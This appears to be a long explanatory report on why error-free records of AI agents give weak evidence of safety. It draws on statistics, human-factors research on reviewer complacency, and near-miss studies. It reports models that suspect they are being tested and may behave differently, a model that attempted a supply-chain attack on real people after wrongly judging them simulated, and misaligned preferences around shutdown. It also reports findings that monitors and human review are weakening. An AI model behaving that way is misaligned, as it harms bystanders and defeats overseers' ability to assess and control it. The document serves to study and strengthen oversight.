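A safeguard can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarizing the company's risk assessment, reports a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, an automated filter that screens for misuse related to chemical and biological weapons. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Anyone relying on the absence of alarms during those months would have overestimated the protection.

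### Models that suspect a test

Organizations can try to increase n faster by running tests, which are cheap and can deliberately include dangerous situations. An error-free record in tests predicts behavior in real work only if the model behaves the same way in both, and current models often identify a situation as a possible test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) describes how several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. A Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. If a model behaves better whenever it has this thought, only the other 4% of test runs show how it acts without it. Of 10,000 error-free test runs, only 400 would then count, and the upper bound on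 the failure rate would be 0.75% instead of 0.03%.

That is close to a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and carry on as it would have anyway. It may also wonder about tests during real work, which would make tests and deployment more alike than the calculation assumes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. Investigators use interpretability tools to read a model's internal states during an audit, and a judge scores whether treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. If those transcripts provide no evidence, 10,000 clean runs count as 5,700, and the bound is only about 0.05%. The 0.05% and 0.75% bounds rest on different tests and different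 definitions of suspicion, so the gap between them mostly shows how little anyone knows about the size of the effect. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often suspicion occurs but gives almost no estimate of how it changes behavior, or even in which direction. METR (2026) raised a related concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

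A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. During the AISI exercise described above, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people depend on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

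An organization might therefore dismiss a bad test result because the model believed nothing was real. Järviniemi and his coauthors recommend against this and treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. The incident supports their advice, since the people were real and the model had wrongly concluded otherwise. A clean test result deserves more skepticism than a bad one, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also produce a clean result.

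### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers would like to know about a one-in-a-million failure without waiting for a million tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to make this possible by getting more information from each query. An ordinary test runs a query once and records whether the model misbehaved. Jones and his coauthors, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the bad behavior, for example by running it a hundred times and counting. A query that elicits bad behavior 1% of the time is far more dangerous than one that never does, but in a single run both will usually look harmless.

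The method then examines how the elicitation probabilities of the most dangerous queries rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 elicit the behavior with a probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 1%. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent has shrunk in size from 3 to 2, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same ratio with every tenfold increase in queries. The next two sizes are 1.33 and 0.89, so the worst query among 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst among 100,000 about 13%. To make these predictions, the researchers define a score, −log(−log p), that should increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They justify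 this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in that experiment, 72% were that close. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a developer overconfident. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler approach that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

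A separate experiment is closer to the concerns of organizations that deploy agents. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, covering various industries and personalities. They then gave the model two-option questions in which one choice was misaligned. In one example, it had to judge whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. They tried to forecast what share of system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned choice, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, which is poor by most standards but far better than the simpler approach's factor of more than 12,000. The rule of three gives only an upper limit here and doesn't account for how close each prompt came to making the model prefer the misaligned choice.

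Several limits keep the method from solving the problem of clean records. The experiments extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, and the researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. Because each forecast depends on ten values, an unusual sample can make it inaccurate. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, which is false when users find new applications, attackers adapt, or the model distinguishes tests from real work. Developers must decide in advance which behavior to look for and be able to recognize it, so the method doesn't help with failures nobody has thought of. Finally, repeating a query 100 times takes little compute for a short question but far more for a six-hour agent task.

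Jones and his coauthors suggest using the method during deployment to track how close a model is coming to a bad action and forecast how long the deployment can continue at low risk. This would avoid some of the mismatch between tests and real use. It would also give an organization a gradually rising warning, which a count of severe failures can't provide while it remains at zero.

### Trust that rests on limited capability

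A system can have a clean record because it doesn't try to do harm, because safeguards stop it, or because it isn't capable enough to succeed. All three produce the same record, but limited capability stops preventing harm as models improve.

For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher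 risk if one existed. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic hurt its reputation by allowing this criticism to be published, so there is little reason to think the published version is harsher than the reviewers' real view.

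As models become more capable, serious harm can become more frequent even if they attempt harm no more often. The rate of serious harm is roughly the rate at which a model attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model makes a harmful attempt in one task out of 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, serious harm occurs once in a million tasks. An organization would have a 99% chance of seeing none in 10,000 tasks. Suppose a new model makes attempts equally often, but half of them succeed. Serious harm now occurs once in 2,000 tasks, or 500 times as often. The organization could have seen this risk in its old record only if it had counted failed attempts, of which there would have been about ten in those 10,000 tasks.

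Capability-based trust therefore needs regular measurements of capability, which are becoming harder to make. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged, partly from trends and information supplied by Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR had much more access to Anthropic's data, but was still uncertain about the July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that those models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

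As the capability argument weakens, trust has to rest more on safeguards such as automated monitors. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Ordinary deployers face a smaller version of this problem. If a firm lets an agent work unsupervised near customer records because the current model isn't capable enough to get past the access controls, it should record that reason with the permission, so that whoever installs the next model knows to test whether it still holds.

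## Keeping reviewers attentive during long runs without errors

Human review protects against severe misbehavior only if reviewers would still notice it after thousands of harmless cases. Psychologists began studying this problem decades before AI agents existed, mostly by observing individuals in sessions lasting minutes or hours. They have repeatedly found that people miss rare failures. They disagree about how much of this comes from inattention and how much from a sensible use of time, and the answer affects which remedies are worth trying.

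### Watching automation while doing other work

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

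After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants were much worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it alternated. When people had nothing to do except watch the systems, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when other tasks competed for their attention and the automation's reliability stayed constant. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because some of the participants with constant reliability had the less reliable version of the automation.

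Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the studies that followed and also concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. This is discouraging for software firms, because their engineers usually supervise an agent while doing other work, and being able to do that is a large part of the agent's appeal.

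One objection to the 1993 experiment is that its automation failed unrealistically often. Even at the high setting, the routine missed about 12% of malfunctions. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, and notes that their operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The experiment might therefore understate the problem, because an engineer whose agent has never done anything terrible lacks the participants' recent experience of seeing the system fail. It might also overstate the problem, if a single shocking failure is more noticeable than another missed malfunction.

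Later experiments examined the first or only failure. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed just once. When participants also had other tasks, they were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early, so the effect does not require frequent failures.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways a trusted aid can fail for the first time. Participants controlled a simulated industrial process with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People became slower and somewhat less accurate when the aid disappeared, but their accuracy fell much more when it gave wrong advice. The researchers attribute this larger drop to automation bias, the tendency to follow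 an automated system's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Reviewers of AI agents often face this more harmful kind of failure, for example when an agent proposes a destructive command and describes it as routine cleanup.

### Checking without noticing

Experiments in Berlin suggest that requiring checks and logging whether people did them would solve only part of the problem of complacency, because complacency involves more than skipping checks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Fourteen diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis, which they could verify by clicking on the system's readings. The researchers warned this group that the aid was not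 perfect and told them to verify each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly.

During the error-free run, participants gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They continued to open about 93% of the essential ones, so a manager who saw only the click logs would have had little reason for concern. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 participants accepted it, while 13 of the 14 people working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as before.

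In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decisive choice and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had accepted a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the essential readings. Four of those five couldn't correctly report the readings. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have matched the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one participant had understood the contradictory data and followed the aid anyway.

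The length of the run without errors mattered less than the researchers expected. Among participants who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that a longer run made people more likely to accept an error. Having seen the aid fail before mattered more. Participants who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted the later wrong diagnosis in 2 of 44 cases (4.5%), compared with 9 of 44 (20%) among those who had not. These numbers are small, and as Manzey and colleagues point out, a laboratory has to compress into hours what normally develops over months.

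The experiments also give mixed support to the popular idea that automation is like a tree, which falls harder the taller it grows. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) makes this comparison because automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails. In the first Berlin experiment, the aid that did the most work led people to skip the most laborious verification steps, but they accepted its wrong diagnosis no more often (36%) than people with simpler aids (43% and 50%). With 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

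Programmers who supervise AI agents can likewise check code without noticing its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers made sure the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. They told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

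In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's code beyond what the task required, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They didn't recognize that evidence in five cases. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, but a test with a canceled charge couldn't, even though it looked relevant.

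When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

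### The effect of rarity

People also miss rare things when they have no automation to trust and no other task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, a pattern researchers call the low-prevalence effect. They looked at every image but gave up the search sooner when tools were rare.

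Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgments, shows why rarity can have this effect even if people see equally well. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a command is dangerous. She compares how likely it is that a dangerous command would look like this with how likely it is that a harmless one would. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should flag the command when the ratio of these likelihoods exceeds

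((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence of dangerous commands. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Suppose also that dangerous commands look more suspicious than harmless ones by two standard deviations on average, with both following bell curves of the same width. Then she catches 84% of the dangerous commands at 50% prevalence but only about 10% at 1% prevalence. Her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. She just demands much stronger evidence before she says no.

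The searchers in the 2005 experiment changed much less than this. The formula puts the threshold at 1% prevalence back at 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer should then catch 84% again. A ratio that high is quite plausible for severe misbehavior. But an organization can make the effect worse if its reviewers mostly hear about their false alarms, because they may then act as if those were the worse mistake.

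Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how much of the effect comes from perception. When participants could take back their last answer, they corrected many of their misses, which suggests they had noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people still often missed some kinds of rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A short pause before an agent runs an approved command would give reviewers a similar chance to correct themselves, but only for mistakes they notice at once.

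### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In the largest test of human review in this field, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and approved or refused its permission prompts. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the prompt's text had changed.

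Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% that came after 50 or more other prompts.

That decline is expected from the research on rare failures, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. So most of the testers who missed it were not worn down by a long session. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or never have thought of the prompts as something to read.

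The comparison between early and late cases is also weakened by the fact that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. This matters little if the command appeared at a random point. But if its timing depended on how someone worked, testers who click through prompts quickly could be overrepresented among the late cases, and the drop would partly reflect differences between testers.

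It is harder to say how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if files were deleted in somebody else's test environment. An engineer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, while real misbehavior can be much less obvious, such as a file upload that looks normal except for its destination. And each tester met a dangerous command within one session, while an engineer may go for years without seeing one. Some of these differences would make engineers more likely than the testers to catch a dangerous command and others would make them less likely, and the experiment can't show which matters most.

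Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its automated monitor the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad, which is a reason for someone else to replicate the result. But the detection rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% before an organization could sensibly rely on permission prompts as its main protection against severe misbehavior.

### When checking less is reasonable

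Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that missing a failure doesn't prove a person was complacent. A person with several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. They argued that researchers can call someone complacent only if that person checks less than an ideal observer would in the same situation, which requires working out how much the ideal observer would check.

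*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted to define ideal monitoring for a flight simulation with one automated task, and applied its model to earlier data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time, while complacency should have made them worse. On this analysis, their poor performance had some other cause. The Berlin researchers addressed the same criticism by defining in advance which readings a participant needed to open, so they could tell that most of the readings people stopped opening were optional.

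People who use AI at work often describe their own checking as a choice. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or already confident in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said lapses in checking were a problem of discipline, not awareness. But some admitted that when they were busy they might not notice they had stopped checking, and several realized it only after something had visibly gone wrong.

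A check is worth doing if the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. If each action an agent takes has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10 per action. A reviewer who catches half of the dangerous actions saves an average of $5 per check, and one who catches 5% saves $0.50. The table adds the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, with reviewer time at an assumed $100 an hour.

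| Detection rate | Value of one check | Longest review worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | 3 minutes |
| 17% (early in a session) | $1.70 | 61 seconds |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $1.36 | 49 seconds |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.50 | 18 seconds |

Reviewers who check inattentively therefore have less reason to check. A bored reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous actions is right that her reviews aren't worth a minute each, but if she starts skimming, she catches even fewer and each review is worth even less. A reviewer who catches half would be right to spend three minutes on each. Both are acting reasonably given their detection rates, and an organization can get stuck with the first kind of reviewer when it could have had the second. Asking reviewers how well they are doing probably won't reveal the problem, given how confident programmers were in code whose defects they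 had missed.

The calculation also assumes that one party bears both the effort of checking and the loss from a missed error. Usually the reviewer spends her own time and concentration, while her employer or its customers would bear most of the $1 million loss. She can therefore act rationally in her own interest and still check far less than the organization would want.

A more basic problem is how reviewers estimate the 1 in 100,000 figure. They tend to check less as they gain experience, but a clean record is weak evidence about failures this rare. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw that strikes once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 clean tasks lowered the probability of the flaw, and so the value of checking for it, by less than a tenth. The argument that reduced checking is rational therefore works well for routine errors, which would have shown up by then, but it doesn't justify checking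 much less for severe misbehavior just because none has occurred.

Checking less can also change how the party being checked behaves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which users repeatedly decide whether to adopt a developer's AI and whether to pay to check it. Developers choose between a safe system and an unsafe one that costs less to build. The model treats trust as reduced monitoring. For example, one type of user checks every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, this strategy costs 47.5% as much over ten rounds as checking every round.

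In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe systems was smaller than the cost of making them safe, so developers had a reason to make them safe only if users would notice and leave. When checks were cheap, all developers soon built safe systems. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit a user got from a safe system, users cycled between checking and not checking. They saved money by not checking, developers responded by making less safe systems, and checking then spread among users until developers improved. When a check cost a quarter of the benefit, users mostly stopped checking, developers built unsafe systems, and users then abandoned the technology. In a separate set of simulations, where users learned by trial and error, safe development survived higher checking costs because a minority of users continued to check.

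The model is about users checking on companies, so its findings apply only partly to reviewers checking on an agent. A company may respond to whether customers are checking, but an agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction would have done so whether or not anyone was reading. The two cases are more alike if a vendor spends less on safety because its customers have stopped looking, or if an agent behaves worse when it expects no one to look. The 1 in 100,000 rate is then not fixed, and a reviewer who relaxes because it is low may help to raise it.

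### Remedies and their effects

In the 1993 experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. An organization is unlikely to deliberately make its agent worse for 10 minutes at a time, but it can create some of the same variation by planting harmless failures. In the Berlin study, an early failure reduced later errors from 20% to 4.5%, which also suggests that experiencing failures helps keep people attentive.

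It isn't clear how long such an effect lasts. In Berlin, participants who had seen the aid fail kept opening about 97% of the essential readings through 20 correct diagnoses, even as their trust in the aid recovered. In the coding experiment, the effect seemed to fade almost at once. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks. The results of the two studies might also differ because of the work itself. The Berlin students just had to keep following a fixed procedure they had learned, while the programmers had to think of a new test each time. If so, an organization that wants a scare to have a lasting effect should add a specific check rather than rely on people's general alertness.

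Having people do the work themselves for a while has also helped. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one from 1993 and, midway through, had some participants do the automated task by hand for 10 minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected more of its failures than those who had not done the task by hand. A software team might similarly have reviewers regularly write some of the code or run some of the commands themselves. This uses some of the time that the agent saves, but it preserves the skill that reviewers need to judge the agent's work.

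Rotating reviewers is a more common suggestion, since people do worse as a session goes on. Anthropic's experiment suggests that rotation would help only to a limited extent with permission prompts. If a fresh reviewer performs like a tester early in a session, rotation would raise the detection rate from about 5% to about 17%, and reviewers would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Relieving reviewers of other duties has better support, because people in the 1993 experiment detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. But a dedicated monitor costs a full salary, and people in the research on low prevalence missed many targets even when they had nothing else to do.

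Feedback may improve the quality of checks more than their number. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They did extra checking about as often as before (in 91% of cases versus 92%), but they were better at recognizing a defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence didn't become more accurate.

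Showing reviewers fewer, more serious prompts is probably the most promising change to permission systems, although the evidence is indirect. Suppose a filter approves 99% of the harmless commands in the earlier example and sends every dangerous one to a reviewer. The chance that a given prompt is dangerous then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Checking a prompt is worth $500 if the reviewer catches 50% of dangerous commands, and $50 if the reviewer catches only 5%. Reviewers would have a hundredth as many prompts to read, and the low-prevalence effect should weaken somewhat. Users are also more willing to reject an agent's plans than its individual commands, which fits this idea, but plans differ from commands in other ways.

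Too many prompts can also lead people to abandon review. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the automated monitor because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. With the monitor on, Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person who sees a prompt then has good reason to read it. However, she never sees a dangerous command that the monitor mistakenly clears, so reducing prompts makes reviewers more useful only to the extent that the monitor sends them the right commands.

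## Noticing when near misses have become routine

An organization can fail to learn from a problem even when its reviewers catch it, write it up and discuss it. This happens most easily with a near miss, meaning a failure that could have done serious harm but did not. People may take a near miss as a warning, or as a sign that the system can survive such failures. After several near misses, the organization often adopts the second, more comfortable interpretation as its official view. Most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, drug companies and laboratory experiments, and researchers have only begun to apply it to AI.

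### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket joint that rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal. The official inquiry described production pressure, rule violations and a cover-up, which suggested that managers had knowingly risked lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reexamined the history of the decision and disagreed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct", and that NASA had reached its decision by following its own procedures.

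The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared anyway, NASA went through roughly the same steps each time:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion of a ring.
2. Officials formally recorded it as a potential danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence and often made a repair. One repair, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, was a heat-resistant putty.
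4. Officials formally accepted the risk that remained.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back.

The safe return then became evidence at the next review, where engineers compared new damage with what the last review had accepted instead of with the original design. Suppose each review accepts damage 20% worse than the one before. After ten more reviews, the organization accepts damage six times as bad as it did at the start, although nobody approved more than a 20% increase at any one review. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because no disaster has followed. She told *Astronomy* magazine that it went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

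An ordinary compliance audit would probably have missed this because the paperwork was in order. An auditor could have seen the problem only by comparing the latest accepted damage with the 1977 standard.

Vaughan can be right about how the risk came to look acceptable even if NASA's managers were wrong to accept it. Some critics think her account is too forgiving of the agency. Nobody forced NASA to keep flying a joint that performed outside its design, and engineers had warned about the cold before the last launch.

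In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation of why practice tends to move toward danger. He pictured work as taking place inside three limits. The organization runs out of money beyond the first, staff have more work than they will put up with beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push to cut costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move work toward the third limit. People also find out quickly when they are over budget or overworked, but may get no sign that they are close to an accident.

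Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could hide the drift. If one layer lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Each department can then relax its own precautions, counting on the others', until all the layers are weak at once. His model is a way of describing accidents more than a tested theory, and it is hard to refute because almost any accident fits the description of work that crossed a limit. It does usefully predict that practice will drift even if nobody is careless or dishonest.

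### How people judge a lucky escape

Schedule pressure, engineering culture and past successes were mixed together at NASA, but experiments can isolate the effect of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on which version they read. Participants gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the one who escaped failure by chance, and rated both significantly differently from the one who failed. The NASA employees and contractors made the same judgment as the students.

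In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that this wasn't a rational response to the near misses. People felt safer after a near miss, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is mild, so a lower estimate might have made the riskier choice rational.

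A near miss is partly good news, but it can still be a reason to raise the estimated risk. Suppose engineers think a flaw appears on 1 flight in 100 and, when it does, causes a disaster either 10% or 50% of the time, with both rates equally likely. The risk per flight is then 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. Now the flaw appears and no disaster follows. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is the milder kind rises from 50% to 64%, and the average chance of disaster when it appears falls from 30% to about 24%. But the engineers have also learned that the flaw is more common than they thought. If they now expect it on 1 flight in 10, the risk per flight is 2.4%, eight times what it was, so anyone who considered only the safe outcome would wrongly lower their estimate.

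The other shuttle disaster shows that a few lucky escapes are weak evidence of safety. Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and luck prevented a disaster each time. After seven strikes without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next strike would be fatal is 35%. This figure comes from the exact formula behind the rule of three, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few strikes.

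Past luck also affects risk-taking when it obviously carries no information about what will happen next. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants predicted five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take a sure 25 cents or bet on getting at least a certain number right, with the prize doubling at each step up to $8 for all five. Betting on at least three has the highest average payout, $1, while betting on all five averages only 25 cents. Earlier tosses don't change these odds, but in three experiments people who had done well on the first five placed riskier bets. An earlier experiment with a simpler, two-option measure did not detect the effect.

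Career incentives can reinforce this inside a firm. The survey in *Bold or reckless?* (2020) asked people to compare an employee who took a risk that paid off with one who avoided the risk. On average, respondents gave the successful risk-taker a 79% chance of being the one promoted and a 27% chance of being the one laid off. The survey measured opinions about imaginary employees rather than actual promotions. But if staff believe a successful gamble will help their careers, they have little reason to report how close it came to failing.

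How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. In experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risk after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, but more precautions after ones they saw as disasters that almost happened. An incident report that opens with "no customer impact" therefore encourages readers to see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, even if the report is accurate.

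### What firms remember after a failure

Organizations that learn so little from near misses might learn more from real failures. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, separated the effects of past successes and past failures on the performance of organizations that launch rockets into orbit. The organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it might occur in other industries.

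In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai illustrates the finding with two shuttle flights. On a flight of Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission went ahead as planned, with little follow-up. The same hazard later destroyed Columbia, and that loss stopped all shuttle flights and led to a major investigation with 29 recommendations. NASA had much of the same information after the Atlantis flight, but it had classed that flight as a success.

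Drug companies also react strongly to failure, at least for a while. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 firms had a serious error, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or a new boxed warning on its label. Afterwards, these firms applied for significantly fewer patents, the researchers' measure of attention to innovation. They also did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials, the measures of attention to safety. Over time the effect weakened and the firms drifted back toward their earlier behavior.

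Regulators may account for some of this. An agency that has just seen a drug go wrong is likely to ask for more trials, and a firm that complies may not have changed its priorities. If the extra testing was partly a response to outside pressure, it makes sense that the testing would fade when the pressure did. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes fading outside pressure as one cause of forgetting. The media and the public move on, while the firm's early success in preventing a repeat gives it a false sense of security. Staff turnover, reorganizations and new executives also contribute.

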